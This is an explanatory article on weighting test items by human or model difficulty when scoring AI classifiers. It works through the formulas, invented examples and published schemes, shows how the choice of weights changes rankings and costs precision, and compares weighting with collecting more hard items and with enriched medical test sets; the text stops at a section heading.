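# Weighting test cases by how hard they are for human raters when scoring an AI classifier

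## Scoring a classifier against human labels, and the case for counting hard items more

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It may sort photographs by the object they show, or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. To test it, researchers run it on a test set, a collection of cases that were kept out of its training and already have answers. Each case is called an item, and the answer treated as correct is its reference label. Reference labels usually come from people. Anyone who labels items is called a rater, whether a crowd worker paid by the task or a consultant radiologist.

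The usual score is the share of items the classifier gets right, with every item counting the same. Some researchers object that this gives a classifier as much credit for a picture anyone could name as for one that makes experts hesitate. They propose difficulty weighting, which counts items more the harder they are for human raters. They estimate an item's difficulty from how much the raters disagree about it or how long they take to label it.

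*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) reports a test of six language models on a narrow marking task. Each model read conversations in which a high-school student explained a maths answer to a chatbot, and classified one stated criterion as "met" or "not met". Three expert raters independently judged each of 2,100 items, and the majority choice became the reference label. The raters were unanimous on 1,887 items (90%) and split two to one on the other 213. The models matched the reference label on between 88.2% and 92.9% of items. Those figures slightly overstate the models' ability, since three quarters of the reference labels were "not met", and a program that always gave that answer would have scored about 75%.

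Raters often agree much less than this. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked eight people to sort photographs of retired data-centre hardware into 24 kinds of part, or "none". Two people who labelled the same image chose the same class 74.0% of the time. When one person saw an image again about 200 tasks later, they gave the same answer only 84.0% of the time. A modern image-recognition network scored 64.3% against the resulting labels on 9,761 test images. Some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, or images with no single right answer, but the score doesn't show which.

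### Accuracy, with and without weights

Suppose a test set has n items. Write cᵢ = 1 if the classifier's answer to item i matches the reference label, and cᵢ = 0 if it does not. Accuracy is the average of these ones and zeros:

accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

In a test of 100 items, each further right answer adds one percentage point, whichever item it is. The difference an item makes to the total score between a correct and a wrong answer is its item weight, and in plain accuracy that weight is 1/n for every item. Weighted accuracy lets it vary. Each item gets a positive number wᵢ, and the score becomes

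weighted accuracy = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

or, in words, the sum of wᵢ·cᵢ divided by the sum of wᵢ. The division keeps the score between 0 and 100%. If all the w's are equal, the formula gives plain accuracy again, and doubling every one of them changes nothing. Only the ratios between them matter.

An invented example shows the effect the ratios can have. Two classifiers, A and B, are tested on the same set of 80 easy items and 20 hard ones.

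| Classifier | Easy items right (of 80) | Hard items right (of 20) | Accuracy | Score if each hard item counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 8 | 86% | 72.9% |
| B | 72 | 13 | 85% | 79.3% |

A wins by one point on plain accuracy. Counting each hard item three times means giving easy items w = 1 and hard items w = 3, for a total weight of 80 + 60 = 140. A then scores (78 + 24)/140, or 72.9%, and B scores (72 + 39)/140, or 79.3%, so B now leads by more than six points on the same answers. Both scores have dropped because both classifiers do worse on the hard items, which now make up 43% of the total weight instead of 20%. Weighted and plain scores are therefore not comparable, even for the same classifier.

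A gets six more easy items right than B but five fewer hard ones, so a small extra weight on hard items puts B ahead. If a hard item counts r times as much as an easy one, A scores 78 + 8r and B scores 72 + 13r, and B leads once r exceeds 1.2. Published schemes give hard items much more weight than that. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of mathematics problems, counts a problem from the top of its four levels eight times as much as one from the bottom. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a score that weights each question by the inverse of the share of attempts that solve it.

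The gap between easy and hard items in the example is large but plausible. *Difficulty Translation in Histopathology Images* (2020) reports the AUC of a classifier of tissue images, which is the probability, here in per cent, that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100. The classifier scored 91.3 on images with high agreement among the raters and 66.0 on images with low agreement. Its score on the whole test set was 83.1, which on its own does not show how far apart the two groups are.

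### The argument for difficulty weighting

Set out in steps, the case for weighting runs like this:

1. Items differ in difficulty.
2. The behaviour of raters measures that difficulty.
3. Success on a harder item is better evidence of what a classifier can do, or matters more, than success on an easier one.
4. Therefore harder items should count for more.

The evidence supports Premise 1. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) ran eleven image classifiers with deliberately different designs on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. If all the images had been equally hard and the models had made their mistakes independently, the models would all have been right, or all been wrong, on very few images. Instead, nearly every model got the same 46.0% of the images right and the same 11.5% wrong. That left 42.5%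 of the images to account for the differences between models.

Premise 2 turns difficulty into something a researcher can record. One sign of difficulty is agreement, or how consistently independent raters give an item the same label. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu use pairs of sentences that five people had labelled, and assume that pairs with four votes for the winning label are harder than unanimous ones. The other common sign is response time, or how long a rater takes to answer. For *How hard can it be?* (2017), people said whether a named kind of object was in a picture, and the time they took became the picture's difficulty score. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) uses both signs. Burleigh also uses both, and found that they are loosely related. Experts took longer on items that split their votes,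 but the correlation between disagreement and time was 0.323, where 1 would be a perfect match. Noise in the measurements could explain some of that gap. Premise 2 could be wrong because raters also disagree or slow down for reasons other than difficulty, such as vague instructions, two labels that both fit, or a phone call.

Premise 3 joins two claims with an "or", and they need different support. One is a claim about evidence, that a right answer to a hard item reveals more about ability. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, treat it as obvious that solving a difficult item is not equivalent to solving an easy one. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) gives an example of two models with the same accuracy, 0.833. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate item difficulty and test-taker ability together from the pattern of right and wrong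 answers. The model that does better on the hard items receives the higher ability estimate. But in that example the harder items also separate strong models from weak ones most sharply, so it isn't clear that difficulty itself explains the higher estimate.

The claim about value is that success on hard items is worth more, whatever it reveals about the classifier. Wang and colleagues make this claim when they call it "inherently unfair" to equate a low-level problem with a top-level one. Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, are more cautious. They imagine a model X that solves all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, and a model Y that solves some hard questions but fewer questions overall. They say that which model should rank higher depends on the application. A and B raise the same question in a milder form. Premise 3 could be wrong because an item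 that every classifier fails separates them no better than one they all pass, and because a user whose own cases are mostly easy may have little reason to prefer B.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that hard items should count more, without establishing how much more. In practice, that choice decides which classifier wins. A ranks first if each hard item counts 1.1 times, but B ranks first if each counts 1.3 times, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either weight.

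### Hard for people, hard for models, costly to get wrong

"Hard" has mostly meant hard for people so far, but the schemes just mentioned don't all use it that way. *PolyMath* takes its levels from human experts, who judged each problem. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* bases its inverse weights on the failures of the models under test. People who say that hard cases "matter more" often mean that mistakes on them do more damage, which is separate from how difficult the cases are.

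Human difficulty is how hard an item is for a specified group of raters under specified conditions. Both must be specified because a scan that puzzles a student may be routine for a specialist, and a picture that is clear when raters can take their time may be unreadable when shown for a tenth of a second. Model difficulty is how often a specified set of models gets the item wrong. Neither definition includes the consequences of an error, which depend on how someone uses the answer.

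Items can be easy for people and hard for models. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) compared an image classifier with human labels for 10,000 small photographs, with about 50 labels each. People found some pictures of aeroplanes easy to label, but the classifier got them wrong. Based on the training images it treated as most similar, Meng and colleagues suspect that it mistook the vapour trail for a bird's neck or leg, or for a branch with a bird on it.

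The widest measured gap between people and models is in a counting task, which falls slightly outside classification. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a test in which people and models saw two views of an object built from coloured blocks and reported the number of blocks of each colour. The 30 volunteers answered one such question each and got 93.3% right. The best of the sixteen models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 7.2%. The best models did better than the volunteers on two other tasks with the same kind of object, one of which was judging whether it would fit inside a container. Difficulty for models can also change quickly. Further training on 800 examples raised one model's score on the colour counts from 3.0% to 68.6%, while the items stayed just as hard for people. The definition therefore has to name the set of models.

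Difficulty ratings that people assign in advance are no more reliable as a guide to what is hard for models. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators sorted 406 questions on Indian financial regulation into easy, medium and hard by the number of reasoning steps each required. Accuracy fell from easy to medium and again from medium to hard, as it would if the ratings tracked difficulty for models, in only three of the twelve models.

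In the reverse case, items are hard for people and easier for models. One example is telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance. By any measure based on human performance, these items are about as hard as items can be, yet the paper's own classifier, trained on only 2,071 images, was right 69% of the time. Larger training sets help a good deal. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a classifier built from some 175,000 photographs that reached 86.5%, falling to 78.6% on images from elsewhere.

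The same photographs show that the harm an error can do is separate from how hard the item is, whether for people or for a classifier. Getting a patient's sex wrong from the retina does little harm, since the clinic can simply ask. Missing diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's small vessels that can end in blindness, is much more serious, and Delavari and colleagues list progression to sight-threatening stages among the risks of a late diagnosis. Yet an advanced case, with haemorrhages across the picture, may be easy for both a specialist and a classifier to recognise. A screening test that weighted items by human difficulty would give such a photograph one of the lowest weights, because the raters would all agree on it and answer at once. The score would therefore barely drop if a classifier missed a case that could leave the patient blind.

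## What happens to a score when hard items count more

Weighting items by difficulty requires a difficulty number for each item and a rule for converting that number into a weight. In the argument for difficulty weighting, the number comes from human raters, but in most published schemes it comes from models, often the same ones being ranked. The rules also vary. In one scheme, the hardest items count eleven times as much as the easiest, while another sets no limit on how much more they can count.

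### The published formulas

The simplest rule is the one Wang and colleagues use for *PolyMath*. If a₁ to a₄ are a model's accuracies on the four levels, from lowest to highest, then

score = (1·a₁ + 2·a₂ + 4·a₃ + 8·a₄) / 15

Each of the four levels has 125 problems, and the weight doubles from one level to the next, so the hardest quarter of the problems carries 8/15 of the score, or 53%. One expert assigned each problem's level and two more confirmed it, so the levels reflect experts' opinions of the problems rather than how well they did when they tried them. Doubling is a default setting, and the same reasoning would equally support tripling.

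Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *ILDAE*, use a continuous scale. Each of N items has a difficulty dᵢ between 0 and 1, and its weight is

wᵢ = (1 + μ·dᵢ) / (N + μ·(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N))

The number μ sets how much difficulty matters. At μ = 0 the score is plain accuracy, and at μ = 2 an item of difficulty 1 counts three times as much as an item of difficulty 0. Varshney and colleagues measure difficulty with models rather than human raters, because what people find hard may not match what machines find hard. They trained one language model, RoBERTa-large, under twelve conditions. Seven used different amounts of training data, and five used data with some labels deliberately corrupted. They saved a copy after each of ten passes through the data, which gave them 120 versions. An item's difficulty is 1 minus the average probability that these versions gave to the correct answer, so an item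 is easy if even poorly trained versions give the correct answer a high probability.

They then checked whether the weighted score better predicted how models do on other data. They ranked 27 other models by their scores on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They then compared this ranking with the models' accuracy on other collections of sentence pairs. The correlation was 5.2% higher on average for weighted accuracy than for plain accuracy.

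Mishra and Arunkumar define an easy item as one that very simple classifiers get right. They weight each item by 1/B, where B is the share of those classifiers' attempts that succeed, or sort the items into bands with weights such as 1 and 2. They trained ten models on short movie reviews by professional critics and tested them on longer reviews by the public. Eight of the ten models changed rank when the weights came from B, and nine changed rank when the weights were based on how much an item differed from the training reviews.

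Counts like these overstate the change. In a third variant, which bases the weights on each model's own confidence, six of the ten models changed rank, but only because three pairs of neighbours swapped places. Kendall's tau is a better measure. It is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1. Ten models make 45 pairs, and here 42 kept their order and three reversed, so tau is 0.87.

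Three schemes from 2026 derive the weights from the results of the models being ranked. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, tested 18 AI agents on twelve tasks in running computer systems. Most tasks end with a list of checks, and a check that a share p of all attempts passed gets the weight

w = (1 − p) + 0.1

A check that no agent passes counts eleven times as much as one that every agent passes. An agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest scores about 0.53 instead of 0.875, because that check carries almost half the task's weight. The weights apply only within a task, and all twelve tasks count equally, however hard they are. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a different group of agents would have produced different weights. They froze the weights so that new entrants would not change the published scores.

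The inverse solve rate, w = 1/p, has no upper limit. A question that 90% of attempts solve gets a weight of 1.1, and one that 5% solve gets 20. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* compares 72 ways of ranking 20 models on four sets of Olympiad-style mathematics problems. With 80 attempts per question, most methods gave nearly the same ranking as average accuracy, with a mean tau of 0.93 to 0.95. The difficulty-weighted methods and a few voting rules differed most from the accuracy ranking, and the lowest tau on each set was between 0.68 and 0.79.

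Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, rate a question as harder when abler models fail it, and a model as abler when it solves harder questions. Their procedure divides each question's difficulty score equally among the models that solved it, divides each model's ability score equally among the questions it failed, and repeats until the scores settle. A question's weight is thus its difficulty divided by the number of models that solved it, so a rarely solved question gains from both a higher difficulty score and a smaller divisor. On 30 models and 35,550 questions, the resulting ranking had a tau of 0.85 with the ranking by plain accuracy. One model with 20.2% of its answers right finished above another with 30.5%, because it had solved 5.5% of the hard questions and the other only 2.4%. Human judgments were used only to check the difficulty scores. Twenty volunteers judged which of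 two questions was harder, for 70 pairs, and the scores agreed with their consensus on 90% of them.

A fourth scheme, *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), adjusts for difficulty without weighting individual questions. It generates new factual questions for every test run, so one run may be harder than another by chance. To correct for this, it multiplies a model's accuracy on a run by the run's difficulty relative to the average run. Every question within a run counts the same. It estimates difficulty from how well known the subject is, using signs such as page views, and from how models scored on similar questions.

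The oldest proposal here also changes scoring the most, because it adjusts penalties as well as rewards. In *The Good, the Bad, the Difficult, and the Easy*, Mizzaro (2008) compares scoring to marking an exam, where a lecturer gives more credit for a right answer if the question is hard and penalizes a wrong one less. He applied this to 129 search systems that had each handled 50 topics at TREC, a series of evaluations for search technology. A topic's difficulty was 1 minus the systems' average result on it. The new ranking had a tau of 0.87 with the old one, so about one pair of systems in fifteen changed order. The top 20 places stayed much the same, but a dozen systems lower down moved a long way.

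| Scheme | How difficulty enters the score | Where difficulty comes from | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizzaro | Larger rewards and smaller penalties on hard topics | Average result of the systems being ranked | Tau 0.87 with the unadjusted ranking |
| Mishra and Arunkumar | 1/B, or bands | Simple classifiers, or likeness to the training data | 8 or 9 of 10 models change rank |
| Varshney and colleagues | Weight proportional to 1 + μd | 120 versions of one model | 5.2% higher correlation with results on other data |
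| Wang and colleagues | Weights 1, 2, 4, 8 | Expert opinion | Top level carries 53% of the score |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.1 − p, within a task | The agents being ranked | 7 of 8 checks falls from 0.875 to about 0.53 |
| *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* | 1/p | The models being ranked | Among the methods furthest from average accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Difficulty divided by number of solvers | The models being ranked | Tau 0.85 with accuracy |
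| Robertson and colleagues | Multiplies the accuracy of a whole run | Fame of the subject, and models' scores | Corrects for harder and easier runs |

None of these schemes uses rater agreement or response time, though either would work in some of the formulas. If d is the share of raters who dissent, the items that split the experts in Burleigh's marking test have a difficulty of one third. With μ = 6, each of those items would count three times as much as each of the others, and together they would carry 25% of the total weight instead of 10%.

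### Rewards and penalties

Mizzaro's idea is to reward successes on hard items more and punish failures on easy items more. When items are simply right or wrong, these two adjustments can offset each other so that hard items count no more than easy ones, even though the combination sounds like a stronger form of difficulty weighting.

Suppose item i earns rᵢ points when the classifier gets it right and costs pᵢ points when it gets it wrong. As before, cᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The item contributes cᵢ·rᵢ − (1 − cᵢ)·pᵢ, which equals cᵢ·(rᵢ + pᵢ) − pᵢ. Adding up over all items gives

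total = sum of cᵢ·(rᵢ + pᵢ) − sum of pᵢ

The last sum doesn't depend on the classifier's answers, so it lowers every classifier's total by the same amount and cannot affect the ranking. The rest of the score is a weighted count of right answers, in which item i has weight rᵢ + pᵢ. A test designer can therefore move points between an item's reward and its penalty without changing the ranking, as long as rᵢ + pᵢ stays the same for each item.

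Mizzaro's formula for one topic is

score = [(1 − d)·M + d·(1 − m)] · e^x + d·m, with x = K^(1 − 2d)

Here d is the topic's difficulty and e is the system's result on it, from 0 to 1, which is high when the system ranks relevant documents near the top. M is the best score possible on the easiest topic, m is the worst score possible on the hardest, and K controls how sharply the curve bends. Mizzaro sets M and m to one half and K to 100.

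For a classifier, e can only be 1 or 0, and raising either to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so the exponent has no effect. With M and m both set to one half, the square bracket is also one half, whatever the difficulty. A right answer then scores (1 + d)/2 and a wrong one scores d/2, a difference of one half on every item. Every item therefore has the same weight, and classifiers rank by plain accuracy. Classifier A from the earlier example, with 86 items right, beats B, with 85, no matter which items are hard.

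The reason is clearer when scores are measured from the midpoint of one half. A right answer then gains d/2 and a wrong answer loses (1 − d)/2, as the examiner's principle requires. But as difficulty rises, the penalty for a wrong answer falls by as much as the reward for a right one grows. For hard items to count more, the reward has to grow faster than the penalty falls, so M + m in Mizzaro's formula must be less than 1. If M and m are both one quarter, for example, the hardest item counts three times as much as the easiest.

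Mizzaro's own ranking changed because search results can earn partial credit. A middling result (e = 0.5) on a fairly easy topic (d = 0.25) gives x = 10 and a score of about 0.125, almost the same as for total failure. The same result on a fairly hard topic (d = 0.75) gives x = 0.1 and a score of 0.84, close to the 0.875 for a perfect result. These partial successes produced the tau of 0.87, and they can't occur in a test where every answer is either right or wrong.

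The derivation also applies to the experiments of Mishra and Arunkumar, who give easy items a weight of 1 and hard items a weight of 2, then multiply each weight by a reward for a right answer or a penalty for a wrong one. They list five fixed combinations of reward and penalty: +1 and −1, +1 and 0, 0 and −1, +1 and −0.5, and +0.5 and −1. In all five, a hard item counts exactly twice as much as an easy one. When the weights come from the data, all five must therefore rank models identically, so their agreement does not show that the result is robust.

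Scores change when hard items count more. Mishra and Arunkumar report that their scores fall 25% to 63% below accuracy with one measure of B and 11% to 40% below with another, and they conclude that accuracy inflates performance. If a score subtracts points for mistakes, part of such a fall comes from that penalty and would appear even on a test with no hard items. For example, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that is 80% accurate scores 60% even if all items count equally.

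### When a classifier may decline to answer

The cancellation works only when there are exactly two outcomes. Many classifiers can also abstain, for instance by passing a scan to a doctor when their confidence is low. An abstention receives neither a reward nor a penalty, so the reward and penalty no longer combine into one weight.

Suppose two classifiers, C and D, are scored on 100 items of equal weight, with 0 points for abstaining. C answers every item and gets 85 right and 15 wrong. D gets 80 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 15. If a right answer adds 2 points and a wrong answer subtracts none, C wins by 170 to 160. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong answer subtracts 1, D wins by 75 to 70. The order changes even though the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 2 points in both cases.

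Difficulty-based penalties also affect when a classifier should answer rather than abstain. If a correct answer earns r, a wrong one loses p and an abstention scores zero, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is greater than p/(r + p). With Mizzaro's values measured from the midpoint, that threshold is 1 − d, where d is the item's difficulty. A classifier should then answer an item of difficulty 0.9 if it has more than a 10% chance of being right, but an item of difficulty 0.1 only if that chance is above 90%. The scheme would reward guessing on the hardest cases, where a hospital would want to discourage it.

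The credit for abstaining decided a comparison reported by Robertson and colleagues. Each of their questions is worth three points, one for each fact, and a model that admits it doesn't know gets one point. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave an answer that fitted the subject on 38.8% of questions. Llama abstained on 31.2% and Gemma on only 2.5%, and Gemma more often described the wrong thing. Llama scored 28.9% and Gemma 19.5%. Abstentions added roughly 10 percentage points to Llama's score and less than one to Gemma's, so without that credit the two would be about level.

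The result also fails when some kinds of error are penalized more heavily than others, for example when mistaking a cancer for a harmless skin condition counts as worse than confusing two harmless conditions. It fails too when each classifier has its own weights, as in Mishra and Arunkumar's confidence-based variant.

### What a right answer to a hard item is worth

Premise 3 contains two claims, one about evidence of ability and one about value. People who defend it often add a third, that hard items spread out the models' scores. Any one of these claims can be true of an item without the others being true.

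An item separates the most pairs of models when half the models solve it and separates none when no model solves it, so hard items have no special advantage in spreading models out. If 10 of 20 models solve an item, it separates 10 × 10 = 100 of the 190 possible pairs. An item that only 2 models solve separates 2 × 18 = 36 pairs, the same number as an item that 18 models solve, but weighting by inverse solve rate gives the harder item nine times the weight.

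Gao and colleagues give their largest weight, 1.1, to any check that no attempt passes, which can make a task less useful for ranking agents. Suppose a task has one check that half the attempts pass, with a weight of 0.6, and another that none pass. Passing the first earns 0.6/1.7, or 35%, of the task's points. Without the second check, it would earn all of them. Every task counts equally in the final average, so the second check reduces this task's contribution to the differences between agents by about two thirds. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by removing questions that every model solved or every model failed.

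Varshney and colleagues make the same point about the middle of the range, although they also propose difficulty weighting. To save computing time, they looked for a small set of items that would rank models in the same order as the full test. They chose mostly moderately difficult items and added a few very easy and very hard ones to separate very weak models from each other and very strong models from each other. Rankings based on 1% of the items, chosen this way, had an average correlation of 0.43 with the full ranking across their datasets, compared with 0.31 for a random 1%.

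An item that separates models isn't necessarily good evidence of ability, because luck can separate them too. For example, a classifier on a yes-or-no task might reliably answer 90% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones, and guess at random on the rest. It would get 95% of the easy items right, with about one in twenty of those right answers due to luck. It would get 60% of the hard items right, with two thirds of those due to luck. A right answer on a hard item is therefore weaker evidence of this classifier's ability, and tripling the item's weight also triples the credit for a lucky guess. In item response theory, the best weight for an item depends on how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, which is different from how difficult it is.

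The best evidence for this part of the premise is the improved prediction that Varshney and colleagues found. The gain was modest and came mostly from HANS, which they describe as a hard dataset, so it may only show that success on some hard items predicts success on others. They also inspected 50 of the most difficult SNLI items and found that 72% were mislabelled or ambiguous. Their formula gives the largest weights to these items, where an answer scored as correct may only match a wrong label.

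Zhang and colleagues tried to test the premise in a simulation with 100 invented questions and two imaginary models. Both models got 85 questions right, including all 70 easy ones. The first also solved 10 medium and 5 hard questions, and the second solved 11 medium and 4 hard ones. Zhang and colleagues had decided that solving more hard questions makes a model better, so they ranked the first model higher. Their method also put it ahead, by 100 to 95.5, and they count this match as a success. But the match shows only that the method applies Premise 3, and the result would have been the same if the premise were false. The two models also differ by only one medium and one hard question, which on a real test would be well within chance.

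The claim about value is easier to defend because it can be tied to a particular use. In the earlier example, A is right on 97.5% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, while B is right on 90% and 65%. If 10% of a user's cases are hard, A will be right on 91.8% of them overall and B on 87.5%. If 40% are hard, A will be right on 74.5% and B on 80%. B is the better choice when more than 23% of the user's cases are hard.

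Tripling the weight of hard items gives them 43% of the total. That share is right for a user whose cases are 43% hard, or for one whose cases are 20% hard and for whom a mistake on a hard case is three times as bad as a mistake on any other. A weight chosen this way has a justification that 2, 4 and 8 lack. The justification comes from the user's mix of cases and how bad each kind of mistake is, and difficulty is used only to sort the items into groups.

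### The price in precision

Unequal weights also make a score less reliable, because a few items decide more of it. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size of a weighted test is the number of equally weighted items that would give a score of the same precision, if all items were independent and equally subject to chance. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which equals the number of items when all weights are equal. If a test has 80 easy items with weight 1 and 20 hard items with weight 3, the weights sum to 140 and their squares sum to 260. The effective sample size is 19,600/260, or about 75, so the weighting reduces precision about as much as dropping a quarter of the items from an equally weighted test.

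The loss grows quickly with the weight. When hard items count 1.2 times as much as the others, the weight at which A and B tie, the loss is less than one item. When they count eight times as much, the 100 items are worth only 42 equally weighted ones. *PolyMath*'s 500 problems in each language are worth 331 under its weights, and Burleigh's 2,100 items would be worth about 1,680 if the ones the experts disagreed on counted three times as much as the rest.

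These figures can be too optimistic. Chance affects a result most when success and failure are about equally likely, and a classifier that gets nearly all the easy items right is usually much less likely to get the hard ones right. The items with the largest weights are then also the noisiest. For A, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 2.6 percentage points for plain accuracy and 4.8 for the weighted score. Dropping about 70 of the 100 items at random would increase the standard error by the same amount.

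Weighting turned A's one-point lead into a 6.4-point lead for B, but a wider gap between scores is not by itself a clearer result. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the standard error of B's lead is about 6.9 points, so a fresh set of 100 items could easily put A ahead again. Classifiers tested on the same items tend to fail on some of the same ones, which would reduce the standard error somewhat. Gao and colleagues mention that their weights widen the separation between agents, but that doesn't by itself make their comparison clearer either.

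### Collecting more hard items instead

A researcher who wants hard items to matter more can also add more of them. Using 60 hard items at normal weight instead of 20 at triple weight gives hard items the same 43% share of the score, but lowers the standard error of A's score from 4.8 points to 2.9, because 60 different items measure a classifier's performance more precisely than 20 items counted three times.

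If the budget allows only 100 items, the researcher can use 57 easy ones and 43 hard ones. A's standard error is then 3.4 points, still well below the 4.8 from weighting. The researcher can also use this set to estimate accuracy on the original mix of cases by averaging the results within each group, then weighting the easy group's average at 80% and the hard group's at 20%. For A, this estimate is slightly more precise than the one from the original 100 items (a standard error of 2.2 points against 2.6), and for B it is about the same (3.5 against 3.4). Weighting hard items up therefore loses much more precision than collecting extra ones and weighting them down, which loses little or none.

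Finding more hard items takes a lot of labelling. If one case in five is hard and only raters can tell which, they have to look at about 215 cases to find 43 hard ones, and throwing away most of the easy ones afterwards would be wasteful. Collecting hard items makes sense when some sign of difficulty is easy to get beforehand, or when the step that takes the most resources comes after the labelling.

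The TREC organisers took a similar approach in their Robust Track, which included topics that had proved difficult for earlier systems. Mizzaro objects that this is like an exam with only hard questions, and that it treats all the difficult topics as equally difficult. Keeping the easy items and reporting results for both groups would answer the first objection.

Medical researchers often build test sets with a higher share of difficult cases than a clinic would see, which they call enriched. Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, tested software that marks strokes on brain scans. They already had diagnoses for 3,986 patients, but five doctors had to read each chosen scan twice, once with the software's help and once without, so they picked only 250 scans: 130 with strokes they called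 challenging, 40 with larger strokes and 80 with none. A stroke was challenging if it was very small, or small and scanned within three hours of the first symptoms. Such cases made up 26% of the strokes in the full group and 76% in the test set.

In the full group, radiologists caught 98.4% of strokes in their original reports, and the software caught 96.0%. In the enriched set, the radiologists caught 80.1% and the software 94.1%. A reader who saw only the enriched set would conclude that the software was far better at finding strokes, though it was slightly worse across all patients.

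The way Jeong and colleagues chose the scans explains part of this reversal. They sampled cases so that the software's results would stay close to its results on the full group, but they set no such condition for the radiologists. The definition of a challenging stroke cannot account for the radiologists' drop. The radiologists' reports missed 38 of the 932 challenging strokes in the full group, so a random 130 of those should include about five misses. A detection rate of 80.1% on 170 strokes implies about 34 misses. The test set must therefore have contained far more of the radiologists' mistakes than its stated criteria would produce.

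Enrichment can also change a score when a classifier performs just as well as before. The software's detection and false alarm rates were nearly the same on both sets, but 91% of the patients in the full group had had a stroke, compared with 68% in the test set. As a result, the share of its stroke warnings that were correct fell from 95.2% to 80.0%.

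## Estimating difficulty from agreement among raters

Many test sets already have several labels per item, so agreement is usually the easiest sign of human difficulty to obtain. Four common methods turn an item's votes into a single number. Suppose ten raters each give an item one of two labels and split seven to three.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value for 7 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share | Votes for the most popular label, divided by all votes | 7/10 = 0.70 |
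| Pairwise agreement | Pairs of raters who chose the same label, divided by all pairs | (21 + 3)/45 = 0.53 |
| Entropy | Minus the sum of p·log₂ p, where p is each label's share of the votes | 0.88 bits |
| Match with an independent reference label | Votes for a label established outside the panel, divided by all votes | 0.70 or 0.30 |

The two agreement measures fall as raters disagree more, so 1 minus either of them can serve as a difficulty score. Entropy rises with disagreement, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 bit for an even split between two labels.

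With two labels and a fixed number of raters, majority share, pairwise agreement and entropy always rank items in the same order, but they space them differently. If weights are proportional to difficulty, an item that splits 7 to 3 counts 3 times as much as one that splits 9 to 1 by majority share, 2.3 times by pairwise agreement and 1.9 times by entropy. With more labels, even the order can change. An item that splits 5 to 5 is harder by majority share than one where six raters agree and the other four each choose a different label, but it is easier by pairwise agreement and entropy.

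The fourth measure needs a reference label from outside the panel. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2018), in *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, have experts label a sample of the items and score each one by the share of crowd raters who match the expert. If all ten raters choose the same wrong label, this measure gives the item maximum difficulty, while the other three give it the minimum. If the panel's majority vote is used as the reference label instead, the fourth measure is identical to the first.

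Some schemes combine agreement with other signs of difficulty. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) adds up rater agreement, a classifier's confidence and the time raters took. The raters judged each tweet in up to three steps: whether it was relevant, whether it was factual, and if not, whether it was positive or negative. In one example, all four raters call a tweet relevant, two call it factual, and the other two both call it negative. The combined agreement is 0.78, despite the even split on whether the tweet is factual.

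### Why kappa cannot supply item weights

Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

In Fleiss' kappa, the version for several raters, P is the average pairwise agreement over all items. Pₑ is the agreement expected if raters picked labels at random, in the proportions in which those labels occur across the dataset. In Burleigh's marking test, pairwise agreement is 1 for 1,887 items and 1/3 for the other 213, so P is 0.93. If three-quarters of the individual votes were "not met", as was true of the reference labels, Pₑ is 0.625 and kappa is about 0.82.

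That figure describes the whole dataset and doesn't identify the 213 items on which the experts disagreed, so a weight based on it would be the same for every item.

Applying the formula to one item at a time doesn't help either. For a single item with pairwise agreement Pᵢ, 1 minus the corrected value is (1 − Pᵢ)/(1 − Pₑ). The denominator is the same for every item, so the correction doesn't change the ratios between difficulty scores or between weights proportional to them.

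### How much three votes can show

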